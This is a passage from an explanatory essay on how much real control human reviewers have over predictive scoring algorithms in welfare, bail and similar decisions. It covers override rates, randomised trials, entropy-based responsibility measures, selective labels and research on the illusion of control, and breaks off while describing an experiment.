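# Human control over predictive algorithms in decisions about people: how much there seems to be and how much there is

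## What control over a predictive algorithm consists of

A predictive algorithm is a rule, often learned from past cases, that estimates how likely a person is to do or need something. Courts use such rules to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals use them to identify patients who may get worse, and banks, insurers, employers and welfare offices use them to sort applications. The decisions that follow seriously affect a person's liberty, income, health, work, credit or family. These institutions usually say that a human makes the final decision. How much that human controls depends first on their place in the process.

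### From past data to a decision

An institution starts with records of past cases whose outcome it knows, or thinks it knows. A welfare office, for example, has the details of old claims and a note of whether staff found fraud in each. A computer program searches these records for combinations of details that went with fraud and produces a rule that turns the details of a new claim into a score, which may be a number or a risk category. The institution then sets a threshold, the score above which it flags a case or recommends an action. A flagged case goes to a reviewer, who sees the score or the recommendation and has the formal power to decide. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. The decision subject (the person the decision is about) receives a payment, a refusal or a request for more documents. The institution often adds the outcome to the records it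 will use to train the next version of the rule.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses such a system for advances, which it pays to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a model trained on the outcomes of earlier requests that gives each new request a probability of fraud. Requests that score above the threshold go to staff, according to the legal magazine *Counsel*. A DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. Unusually for a reviewer, this employee does not see the score or learn that the model referred the case. DWP also mixes the high-risk referrals with a control group to guard against human bias.

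DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published that July, uses the human decision as the outcome, counting a referral as correct if a decision maker went on to refuse the payment. A mistaken refusal therefore counts as a success for the model. The department is measuring how often the model and its staff agree, which is close to accuracy only if the staff are usually right.

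### A benefits office with 10,000 claims

A hypothetical benefits office scores 10,000 claims, 300 of which are fraudulent. It flags 1,000 for review, and 200 of those are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The 800 honest claims the office flags are false positives, and the 100 fraudulent claims it does not flag are false negatives. The score is useful because one in five flagged claims is fraudulent, compared with three in a hundred of all claims, but four out of five people whose claims are flagged are honest.

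If the office refused every flagged claim without review, it would make 900 mistakes: 800 refusals of honest people and 100 payments to fraudsters. Perfect reviewers would release all 800 honest claimants and refuse the 200 flagged claims that are fraudulent, leaving only the 100 payments to fraudsters. Reviewers never see those 100 claims, so more time, better training or greater courage would not help them catch any. Real reviewers will do worse. If they release 500 of the 800 honest claimants but also clear 30 of the 200 frauds, the office will make 430 mistakes, including 30 that the reviewers added.

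The office can reduce false negatives by accepting more false positives, or the reverse, by moving the threshold. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price explain in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that an institution that wants to catch more true cases will usually flag more false ones as well. With a lower threshold, the invented office might flag 2,000 claims, catching 260 frauds and missing only 40, but it would put 1,740 honest people under suspicion and double its reviewers' work.

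The office can learn about the frauds it missed only by checking claims it did not flag. DWP does this by sending a random sample of low-risk requests to human decision makers, partly to monitor false negatives. If the invented office checked a random tenth of its 9,000 unflagged claims, it could expect to find about ten frauds and could infer that it was missing roughly a hundred. The other 90 or so would still go through. A real office also knows less than the table shows, because it has only the results of its own investigations, not a column of true answers.

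### Four senses of control

"Human control" can refer to at least four things in an office like this, and any one of them can exist without the other three. Formal authority is the power the rules give the reviewer to decide, whether or not the reviewer uses it. Actual control is the ability, shown in practice, to notice wrong outputs and change the outcome for good reasons. Perceived control is the control that reviewers and institutions believe they have. Apparent control is the control that outsiders, including the people the decisions are about, believe humans have.

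A reviewer can have formal authority over an algorithm's flags and no other control. For example, the rules may allow her to clear any flag, but she receives only a claim number and the word "flagged". She knows she cannot tell the 800 honest claimants from the 200 fraudsters, and the office tells claimants in its letters that a computer decided.

A data clerk in the same office has no formal authority over claims. He types in the wages that employers report, and he notices that some flags come from a misplaced decimal point. When he corrects the figure, the system scores the claim again and the office pays it. He has actual control, at least over this kind of error, though he and his managers think of the work as typing and no claimant has heard of him.

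A supervisor who writes careful notes on flagged claims, believing that they affect the result, has only perceived control if the rules make the flag final, nobody reads the notes, and the office tells claimants that the process is fully automatic. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) gives the more everyday example of placebo buttons in lifts and at pedestrian crossings, which make people feel that they control the doors and signals.

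They also give an example of apparent control. A clerk tells a driver who wants to register a car that the insurance card must be on paper. The driver thinks a good argument might help because there is a person behind the counter, but the clerk knows they have no authority to make an exception.

Formal authority comes in degrees. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify these degrees using computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can calculate. They treat the human as an "oracle", a source that a machine can query in the middle of a calculation. A query counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of results possible, and the power to stop the machine does not count towards this.

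In trivial monitoring, there are no real queries, and the human can only let the process run or halt it, as with a benefits reviewer who can only block a refusal. In endpoint action, there is one real query, at the end, and the human's answer is the output, as when a reviewer chooses between paying and refusing or a DWP employee approves or declines an advance. Involved interaction has more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. For example, a reviewer can question the claimant, correct the income figure, ask for a new score and repeat the process.

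Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction has the most potential for safety, but they find that responsibility for the result becomes harder to attribute the more often human and machine hand the work back and forth. Their scheme describes what the human's answers could change, without assuming that the answers are right. It therefore sets an upper limit on actual control but cannot show how close a reviewer comes to that limit. A reviewer who refuses every flagged claim, whether for lack of time or from automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence), is still at the endpoint in their scheme.

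### Being in the loop and appearing to be

A person in such a position is usually called a "human in the loop". Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use the phrase for systems in which a machine first sorts the cases and a human then has some meaningful influence over particular ones, including the power to override the machine. This definition excludes programmers and designers, who do not deal with individual cases. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also distinguish whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be, two questions that people tend to confuse.

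| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to be in the loop | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| No human appears to be in the loop | Faux automation | Full automation |

Manifest humanity covers most traditional adjudication, as well as a doctor using an imaging machine to help with a diagnosis. A lottery is full automation, which people may prefer because they do not want anyone judging who deserves to win. Skeuomorphic humanity takes its name from design, where a skeuomorph is a feature kept only as ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. The role of the clerk at the car registration counter is similarly ornamental. Faux automation is the reverse. Customers of Expensify, an app for expense reports, believed that software was reading their receipts, but in 2017 they learned that hired workers were transcribing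 some of them by hand.

One institution can occupy several cells at once. In the invented office, the flagged claims belong under manifest humanity if reviewers weigh them and claimants know this. The 9,000 unflagged claims belong under full automation, but they become skeuomorphic if the office announces that "a member of staff decides every claim". The flagged claims can also become skeuomorphic, without any change in the rules, if the reviewers stop reading the files and confirm whatever comes to them.

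Britain's DWP says its "ultimate safeguard" is that a human always intervenes and makes a decision, but in the same document it mentions requests that are "approved automatically". The two statements are consistent if the assurance covers only the requests that the model refers to a human. That is a reasonable promise to make to claimants, who have little reason to object to a prompt payment, but its general wording can wrongly suggest that a human checks every request for fraud.

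The table is an acknowledged simplification. A human can be in the loop to varying degrees. People may also know that a human is involved but be mistaken about what that human does. This is probably the more common error in a benefits office, where claimants can see that there are staff but not what the staff can change.

### Tracking and tracing

A person's presence therefore does little to show that people control an algorithm. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took this view in a September 2026 report, which Crick (2026) discusses in *Human rights in the loop*. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines. He argues that an override button gives little assurance if the reviewer does not understand it, has no time to use it or works for managers who discourage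 its use.

The most developed philosophical account along these lines comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions that they regard as necessary and also intend for automated decisions based on machine learning. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process to include the machine and the people around it.

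Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether it does so depends on how it would have behaved if circumstances had been different. In their example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It gave good results on the pictures it had, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

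The benefits office has two reasons to respond to: honest people should get their money, and fraudsters should not. Suppose its algorithm gives high scores to claimants who have moved house twice in a year, because such moves often went with fraud in the old records. One claimant moved twice to escape a violent partner. If the reviewer can find this out and pays her, the system as a whole tracks the relevant reason, although the algorithm does not. If the reviewer has only the score, he or she would refuse the claim whether or not the claimant was honest, so the system fails to track the reason in her case.

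The 100 missed frauds are harder to judge. Nothing in the office responds to the fact that those claims are fraudulent. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for sufficient responsiveness, and what counts as sufficient varies with the setting. They also do not require the reasons to be the reviewer's. Those of designers, legislators or policymakers may count, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) repeats this reading. If the managers know about the 100 frauds and accept missing them in order to pay 8,900 honest people quickly, the system is tracking the managers' reasons, with no reviewer involved. If the managers have never asked how many frauds they miss, it is difficult to say whose reasons the threshold reflects.

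Treating the reasons of whoever runs the system as the relevant ones creates a difficulty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has satisfied the tracking condition, because the weapon does what he wants. By the same argument, an office that set out to save money by refusing honest claimants would satisfy it too. They accept that control in their sense is necessary for a system to be good but not sufficient. People who disagree about which reasons are relevant may also disagree about whether a system is under control.

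The tracing condition concerns responsibility. It requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Philosophers use the word "tracing" for cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink.

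In the benefits office, the understanding that tracing requires may well exist, but divided between two groups. The data team knows that four flags in five are wrong and assumes that the reviewers will catch the errors. The reviewers know that they will have to answer for refusals, but believe that a flag is nearly always right. No one both knows the error rate and expects to answer for the refusals, so tracing fails, as it does in the paper's example of programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. Telling the reviewers the true figure would largely fix this. But the condition can be met by one person, so a head of data who understood the error rate and accepted responsibility for it would satisfy tracing even if every reviewer remained misled and honest claimants were still refused.

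### The jobs a human may have

How much control a reviewer needs also depends on what the reviewer is for. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely say, and they distinguish nine possible roles:

- correcting the system, whether its facts are wrong, the case is unusual or its results are biased
- taking over or shutting the system down when it fails
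- giving reasons for the decision
- protecting the dignity of the person concerned
- bearing responsibility
- standing in as proof that somebody has done something about the risks
- slowing the process down
- keeping a human in a job (the "warm body" role)
- helping people to use the system.

One person often fills several of these roles, which require different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains decisions needs to understand how the system reached them, but need not be able to change them. Someone whose role is to take the blame needs no powers at all. If a benefits office wants its reviewers to correct its 800 wrong flags but equips them only to explain refusals, they cannot make those corrections.

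Michigan's unemployment agency tried doing without the corrective role. Its MIDAS system accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent were still wrong. The difference may not be due to the reviewers alone, since the cases they handled may have differed from the rest. Both percentages cover only people who were accused, so they don't show how much fraud the agency missed.

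## How actual control can be measured

The Michigan error rates are not enough to determine how much control the reviewers there had. An institution can look for actual control by counting overrides, withholding the score from reviewers in randomly chosen cases, calculating how well the system's output predicts the reviewer's action, or checking whether the overrides were right.

### The override rate

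The override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the recommendation. An office can calculate it from its own records, without an experiment and without knowing how any case turned out.

A low override rate is hard to interpret because it can come from careful reviewers checking a good algorithm or from reviewers deferring to a poor one. Suppose reviewers in two benefits offices each override 5 per cent of flags. In one office, 5 per cent of flags are wrong, so the reviewers may be catching every error. The other is the invented office described earlier, where 800 of the 1,000 flagged claimants are honest. Its reviewers have cleared only 50 claims, so they have refused at least 750 honest people.

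A higher override rate is no more reliable. In the earlier example, reviewers cleared 530 flagged claims, 500 of them honest, and the office made 430 mistakes in all. If they had chosen the 530 claims by drawing lots, they would on average have cleared 424 honest claims and 106 fraudulent ones, and the office would have made 582 mistakes. The override rate is 53 per cent in both cases. Perfect reviewers would have had a rate of 80 per cent. The office could also report a rate of 5.3 per cent by dividing the same 530 overrides by all 10,000 claims, including the 9,000 that no reviewer saw.

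The agreement rate, which is one minus the override rate, overstates the algorithm's influence, though people often read it as a measure of that influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) defines a judge's responsiveness as the probability that she follows a recommendation she would otherwise have rejected. Agreement also includes cases in which she would have made the same decision anyway, so it is always at least as high as responsiveness and may be much higher.

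### Showing the score in some cases and withholding it in others

To tell whether a score influenced reviewers or only matched what they would have decided anyway, researchers need to know how reviewers would have decided without it. They can estimate this on average by having the algorithm score every case but showing reviewers the score only in a random selection. Random selection makes the two groups of cases similar, so any systematic difference between the decisions is due to seeing the score.

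*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of missing a court date or committing a new crime. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail or release the defendant without it saw the assessment only in even-numbered cases. Over 1,891 first arrests, the judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation nearly 70 per cent of the time, but seeing the assessment raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, give or take about four. Taken alone, the agreement rate would greatly overstate the algorithm's influence.

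The 5.6 points are a net figure, so they understate how many decisions the recommendation changed if it also led the judge to do the opposite in some cases. A small effect also does not show whether the judge was exercising independent judgement or ignoring useful advice.

Randomising case by case also works only if seeing the score in one case has no effect on decisions in the next, and Raji and Liu give three reasons why it might. A judge who often sees scores may come to rely on them more, one who sees many high-risk warnings may run out of capacity to act on them, and one who sees the algorithm make mistakes may stop trusting it. Her responsiveness therefore depends partly on how many cases the experimenters provide a score for, where they set the threshold, and how accurate an algorithm they pick.

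An example with invented numbers shows how this can distort the result. Suppose that in 25 of every 100 cases the algorithm recommends detaining someone the judge would have released, and that they agree in the rest. If she sees the recommendations in half her cases, she follows 40 per cent of those she would otherwise have disagreed with, so the algorithm changes 10 decisions per 100 cases in which she sees them. If she saw them in every case, she would be more used to them and would follow 60 per cent, so the algorithm would change 15 decisions per 100. A court deciding whether to adopt the algorithm everywhere needs the second figure, but a case-by-case trial produces the first. If instead the judge can act on only a limited number of recommendations to detain, the trial overstates the algorithm's effect, because she receives half as many as she would after full adoption and follows a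 larger share of them.

Raji and Liu estimated the size of the problem by simulating judges with these habits on the Dane County data. Changing how the scores were divided among the judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women but had little impact for white men. Lowering the threshold, which gave the judges more high-risk warnings, made the measured effect smaller. Raji and Liu built these habits into the simulation, so the results show how misleading a trial could be if real judges had them, but are not evidence that real judges do. The Dane County researchers had tested whether one case affected another and found no effect. Raji and Liu reply that this test reshuffled the order of cases without changing the overall share that came with a score, so it could not have detected an effect of that share.

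Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 accounted for changes in behaviour with repeated use. They propose randomising the reviewers instead of the cases. Some reviewers would always see the algorithm's recommendation, some would never see it, and others would start or stop seeing it at staggered times. Researchers could then compare these groups at any point in the trial.

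| Reviewers compared | Effect measured |
|---|---|
| Always had the recommendation, against never had it | Global: the whole effect of adopting the algorithm |
| Just started, against never had it | Immediate: the effect of seeing a recommendation for the first time |
| Always had it, against just started | Habituation: the effect of getting used to it |
| Just stopped, against never had it | Skilling: the effect on decisions made without it |

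The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation, so a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. For example, recommendations may improve decisions at first and then help less as reviewers begin to accept them all or ignore them all. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the reviewers to find out which. The skilling effect also matters for control, because reviewers who decide worse without the algorithm than colleagues who never had it have lost some of the independent judgement they need to notice its errors.

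This design needs many reviewers. In simulations where reviewers gradually came to agree with the algorithm more, it needed about 175 reviewers to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when past exposure had a strong influence, and nearly 3,700 when the influence was weak. A large hospital group might be able to provide 175 reviewers, but a county court with one or two judges could not.

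### Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure

Two industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University have proposed a measure that needs no experiment. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out to calculate a human's share in determining what a combined human and machine system does. They call this share causal responsibility, and their main example is an autonomous weapon whose operator can approve or stop an attack. For a system that gives one of two outputs, such as "flag" or "no flag", and a human who then chooses between two actions, the formula is

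Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the human's action, Y is the system's output and H stands for entropy.

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a result before learning it. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a reviewer refuses half of all claims, the entropy of her next decision is one bit. If she refuses one claim in ten, her decision is easier to guess and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If she refuses every claim, her decision is certain and the entropy is zero. To calculate entropy, one multiplies the probability of each possible result by its base-2 logarithm, adds the products and reverses the sign.

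H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the reviewer's action once the system's output is known. The formula gives this as a fraction of the total uncertainty about her action. The fraction is 0 if the output completely determines what she does and 1 if it makes no difference.

Suppose a system flags half of all cases, and a reviewer agrees with it equally often whether or not it flags the case. She then also refuses half of all cases, so H(X) is one bit and the responsibility equals the remaining uncertainty, H(X\|Y). If she agrees 90 per cent of the time, H(X\|Y) is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47.

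| How often the reviewer agrees with the system | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Always | 0 |
| 99% of the time | 0.08 |
| 90% of the time | 0.47 |
| 50% of the time (she flips a coin) | 1 |
| Never | 0 |

Equation (1) of Douer and Meyer's later experimental paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), contains an error. H(X|Y) equals the joint entropy H(X,Y), which is the uncertainty about the action and the output together, minus the entropy of the output, H(Y). The theoretical paper has this right, but the experimental paper subtracts H(X) instead. In the example above this makes no difference, because H(X) and H(Y) are both one bit. But for a reviewer who ignores the flags and refuses one case in ten at random, the printed version gives a responsibility of 2.13, when the correct value is 1, the measure's maximum.

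The measure captures a reviewer's influence, not the quality of her judgement. The coin-flipper has the highest possible responsibility although her decisions are worthless. Reviewers with the same responsibility can also make very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose the system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, equally often when it flags and when it does not. One reviewer corrects exactly those cases and makes no mistakes. Another overrides the same number of correct outputs and leaves all the errors in place, so 20 per cent of her decisions are wrong. Both have a responsibility of 0.47.

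The responsibility measure has limits even as a measure of influence. A reviewer who always does the opposite of what the system recommends changes every outcome, but her responsibility is 0 because the output still predicts her actions perfectly. An expert who never looks at the score but reaches the same answer 99 per cent of the time gets 0.08, the same as someone who follows it almost blindly. The override rate has the same ambiguity, and only withholding the score would resolve it.

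The result also depends on which cases are included in the calculation. In the invented benefits office, the reviewers refuse 470 of the 1,000 flagged claims, and the office pays all 9,000 unflagged ones. Over all 10,000 claims, the reviewers' responsibility is about 0.36, and it would be the same if they had chosen the 470 at random. If the office counted only the flagged claims, the figure would be 1, which would suggest that the reviewers had complete control. This is because the system's output is the same for all the flagged claims, so it doesn't help predict which ones the reviewers refuse.

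Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the calculation assumes behaviour is stable over time, which it is not if reviewers learn or tire. They also distinguish influence from good judgement. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), they note that nobody can calculate the average measure from a single event, and they add a separate measure of how reasonable a single action was. It compares the action's expected value with that of the best action available, given what the person knew at the time. The best action gets 1, and worse ones get less. To use this measure, someone has to put numbers on harms such as refusing an honest claimant and paying a fraudster.

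### Whether overrides are right

The most direct test of good judgement is whether reviewers override the right cases. In the benefits office, 500 of the 530 overrides were right, or 94 per cent, but reviewers who cleared flags at random would have been right 80 per cent of the time. The test also needs the share of wrong flags that reviewers corrected, which was 500 out of 800, or 63 per cent. Real institutions, however, usually lack the true answers for a large and unrepresentative part of their cases.

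A decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) analysed in *The Selective Labels Problem*. If a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm would have detained, the court can see whether the police arrest that person again. But if the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can know what that person would have done. A court can therefore check its lenient overrides but not its harsh ones. Similarly, banks see repayment only from people they lend to. In child welfare, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only for families that the agency chose to investigate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that earlier decisions have left the same gaps in the records that algorithms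 learn from.

Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants. The judge releases 40 of them, and the police rearrest 10. Thirty of the 40 overrides, or 75 per cent, appear to have been right, but that figure doesn't show whether the judge picked out the safest defendants or chose at random from a group in which three quarters were safe. That depends on how many of the 60 who stayed in jail would have been rearrested. If none of them would have been, the algorithm was correct for only 10 of the 100 defendants, and if all of them would have been, it was correct for 70.

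A range like this, from 10 to 70, is the most cautious way to deal with the problem and requires no assumptions about the missing cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) develops ranges for comparing algorithms on accuracy and fairness together. It warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. In some cases it can still show that a different algorithm would be more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

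They also show how to get a single figure by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded details, those detained would have behaved like those released. The assumption may be reasonable if the decision depended only on the file. It is a poor basis for judging overrides, because the main argument for having a reviewer is that he or she may notice something not in the file. A man detained because the judge heard him threaten a witness in court is probably more dangerous than a released man with the same record.

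Analysts can get round the problem, while allowing for such hidden information, by comparing decision-makers who differ in leniency. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, starts with the most lenient judge. If she releases 90 of every 100 defendants, the outcomes of those 90 are known. An analyst uses the algorithm to pick the 10 riskiest of them to detain, then compares rearrests among the remaining 80 with rearrests among the 80 whom a stricter judge released. The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses the near-random assignment of bail judges in New York City to make a related correction. If a judge released almost everybody, analysts could observe the misconduct rate of almost the whole population. No such judge exists, so they have to extrapolate from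 the lenient judges they have.

Showing judges the scores in randomly chosen cases also helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this makes it possible to calculate how much the scores change the number of mistakes, even though the total number remains unknown. Imagine 2,000 defendants split at random into two equal groups, with the judge seeing scores for only one group. Without scores, the judge releases 600 people without bail, and 150 of them are rearrested. With scores, the judge releases 580, and 140 are rearrested. The number released who stay out of trouble falls from 450 to 440. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so ten more of these people must have had to post bail when the judge saw scores. The scores have led to ten more unnecessary bail decisions and ten fewer mistaken releases,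 so the number of mistakes has not changed.

The same comparison can test overrides if it is restricted to cases in which the algorithm recommended bail. In Dane County, this test found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it correctly. The method assumes that one case does not affect the next, which Raji and Liu dispute. It also defines a correct decision only by what the defendant would do if released without bail, so requiring bail from someone who would commit a crime with or without it counts as correct, even though the bail does not prevent the crime.

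Where no outcome is available, some researchers turn to the judgement of experts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. If every doctor would send a certain kind of patient home, for example, an analyst can treat those patients as healthy. This is useful if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, the analyst will record it as fact. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions runs a similar risk by treating its staff's refusals as correct.

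Researchers occasionally know that a score is wrong without waiting for an outcome. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child welfare staff whose system had miscalculated some scores, and compared their decisions with both the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen. An institution can create the same opportunity by planting errors. Both methods test whether reviewers notice miscalculated scores, but reviewers who do may still miss a correctly calculated score that is wrong about the person.

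## How much control reviewers believe they have

An institution that has run none of these tests can still ask its reviewers how much control they have, though their answers describe perceived control. Early research on how people misjudge their control used gambling and other games of chance.

### The illusion of control

In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective probability warrants. She predicted that people would become too confident in games of chance with features of games of skill, such as competition, choice, familiarity and involvement. In one of her studies, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it than people who had been given one, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. In another, described by Clark and Wohl (2021), some participants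 learned the three numbers on their ticket over successive days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange each ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned the numbers gradually, 64 per cent kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

The part of this theory about choice has not held up well. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choosing between equivalent options rarely made people feel more likely to succeed. In one experiment, participants either picked a number from one to six or received one at random, then decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to bet on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average.

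Klusowski and colleagues also explain how the older studies could have been misleading. People may keep a ticket because they like the picture on it, or because they would hate to give away a winner. Some may already believe that the middle ticket of three is the lucky one. If they can choose, they will take it and report a good chance of winning, but they believed this before they chose. These objections apply less to the study of gradual involvement, where participants who kept their tickets more often were also more confident of winning.

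Unlike a lottery player, a reviewer usually has some influence, but may misjudge how much it helps. *User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness* (Davis and Kottemann, 1994) examined a situation closer to the reviewer's. Participants planned production for a simulated business, some of them with a "what-if" tool that calculated the consequences of any plan they entered. The tool did not improve its users' decisions, but they believed it did. Someone who tries several plans and picks the cheapest has worked and seen the figures improve, but does not learn how much cheaper the best plan would have been. A reviewer who compares dates and writes notes on a flagged claim may similarly feel effective just from doing the work.

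### Permission to adjust a forecast

People often reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether giving people a little control would reduce it. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to forecast how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model based on the same facts was available, and participants knew its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned more if their official forecasts were accurate.

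Most participants had to decide in advance whether to use the model. Only 32 per cent chose it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent when they could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts. Another group saw each of the model's forecasts and could enter any figure they liked. The model still strongly influenced their answers, which were about 8 percentiles from its forecasts on average, compared with 19 for people who made forecasts without seeing it.

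A second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Dietvorst and colleagues found that reducing the adjustment people could make to a model's forecasts from 10 percentiles to 2 had no detectable effect on how many chose to use the model. They conclude that participants wanted some control over the forecasts but were not looking for more. They did not test limits below 2 percentiles, so people might notice that their control had become trivial if the limit were smaller.

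An adjustment of two percentiles makes very little difference. If a forecast is wrong by 17.5 percentiles, even an adjustment in the right direction leaves an error of at least 15.5. It could matter even less in an office that uses a threshold. Suppose a benefits office refuses all claims that score above 70 out of 100 and lets reviewers change any score by up to 2 points. Reviewers can alter the result only for claims that score between 68 and 72. An honest claimant with a score of 95 will be refused whatever the reviewer thinks. If reviewers are like the participants in this study, they will accept this arrangement almost as readily as one that lets them change scores by 10 points.

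In a third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how well they had done and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process than those who had not, and about equally satisfied whether they could adjust it freely or by at most 10 percentiles. They also came to think better of the model relative to themselves. For the second round, 30 per cent of them chose to use its forecasts without adjustment, compared with 12 per cent of people who had been unable to adjust it earlier. Part of this gap may instead arise because the people who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own and had not seen how inaccurate these would be.

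In the second round, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted the model freely and 17.9 for those who could adjust it by at most 10 percentiles. People who used the model alone did about as well as this last group. People had chosen their methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but those offered limited adjustments also did better overall than those offered unlimited adjustments.

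This result is attractive to a manager with a good model and reluctant staff, because letting staff adjust the forecasts slightly gets them to use the model, and the limit stops them from doing much harm. It also means that reviewers' satisfaction with a process is poor evidence that they can correct it. People show the same preference when the forecasts come from another person. The option to adjust those forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used them from 21 to 41 per cent, similar to the increase from 46 to 69 per cent for the algorithm.

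Forecasting a student's test result from a short record is quite similar to what an admissions officer or a caseworker does with a score. But the participants never met the students, their forecasts didn't affect anyone's education, and they had no information beyond what the model used. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when the person has important information that the algorithm lacks.

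### Judging one's own contribution

Dietvorst and colleagues measured what people chose and how satisfied they were, but not how much people thought they had contributed. Douer and Meyer asked about this in the experiments they designed to test their responsibility measure, which is the share of the uncertainty about a person's action that remains once the system's output is known.

Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory quality inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle that represented an item and decided whether to accept or reject it. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automatic system had classified the item. Participants gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They learned after every trial whether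 they had been right.

Douer and Meyer varied the accuracy of both the people and the systems. For half the participants, the lengths overlapped a lot, so that with the best cutoff they could classify about 69 per cent of items correctly without help. For the other half, the lengths overlapped less, and the figure was about 87 per cent. Every participant did 100 trials with each of two systems, one about 69 per cent accurate and the other about 87 per cent. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly for practice.

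After each set of trials, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about their role, for example that they had relied more on the system than on their own abilities. Douer and Meyer converted the answers to a score from 1 to 7, which was higher for people who thought they had contributed more. They compared these scores with each group's measured responsibility and with the responsibility of an ideal participant who made the best possible use of both the rectangle and the light.

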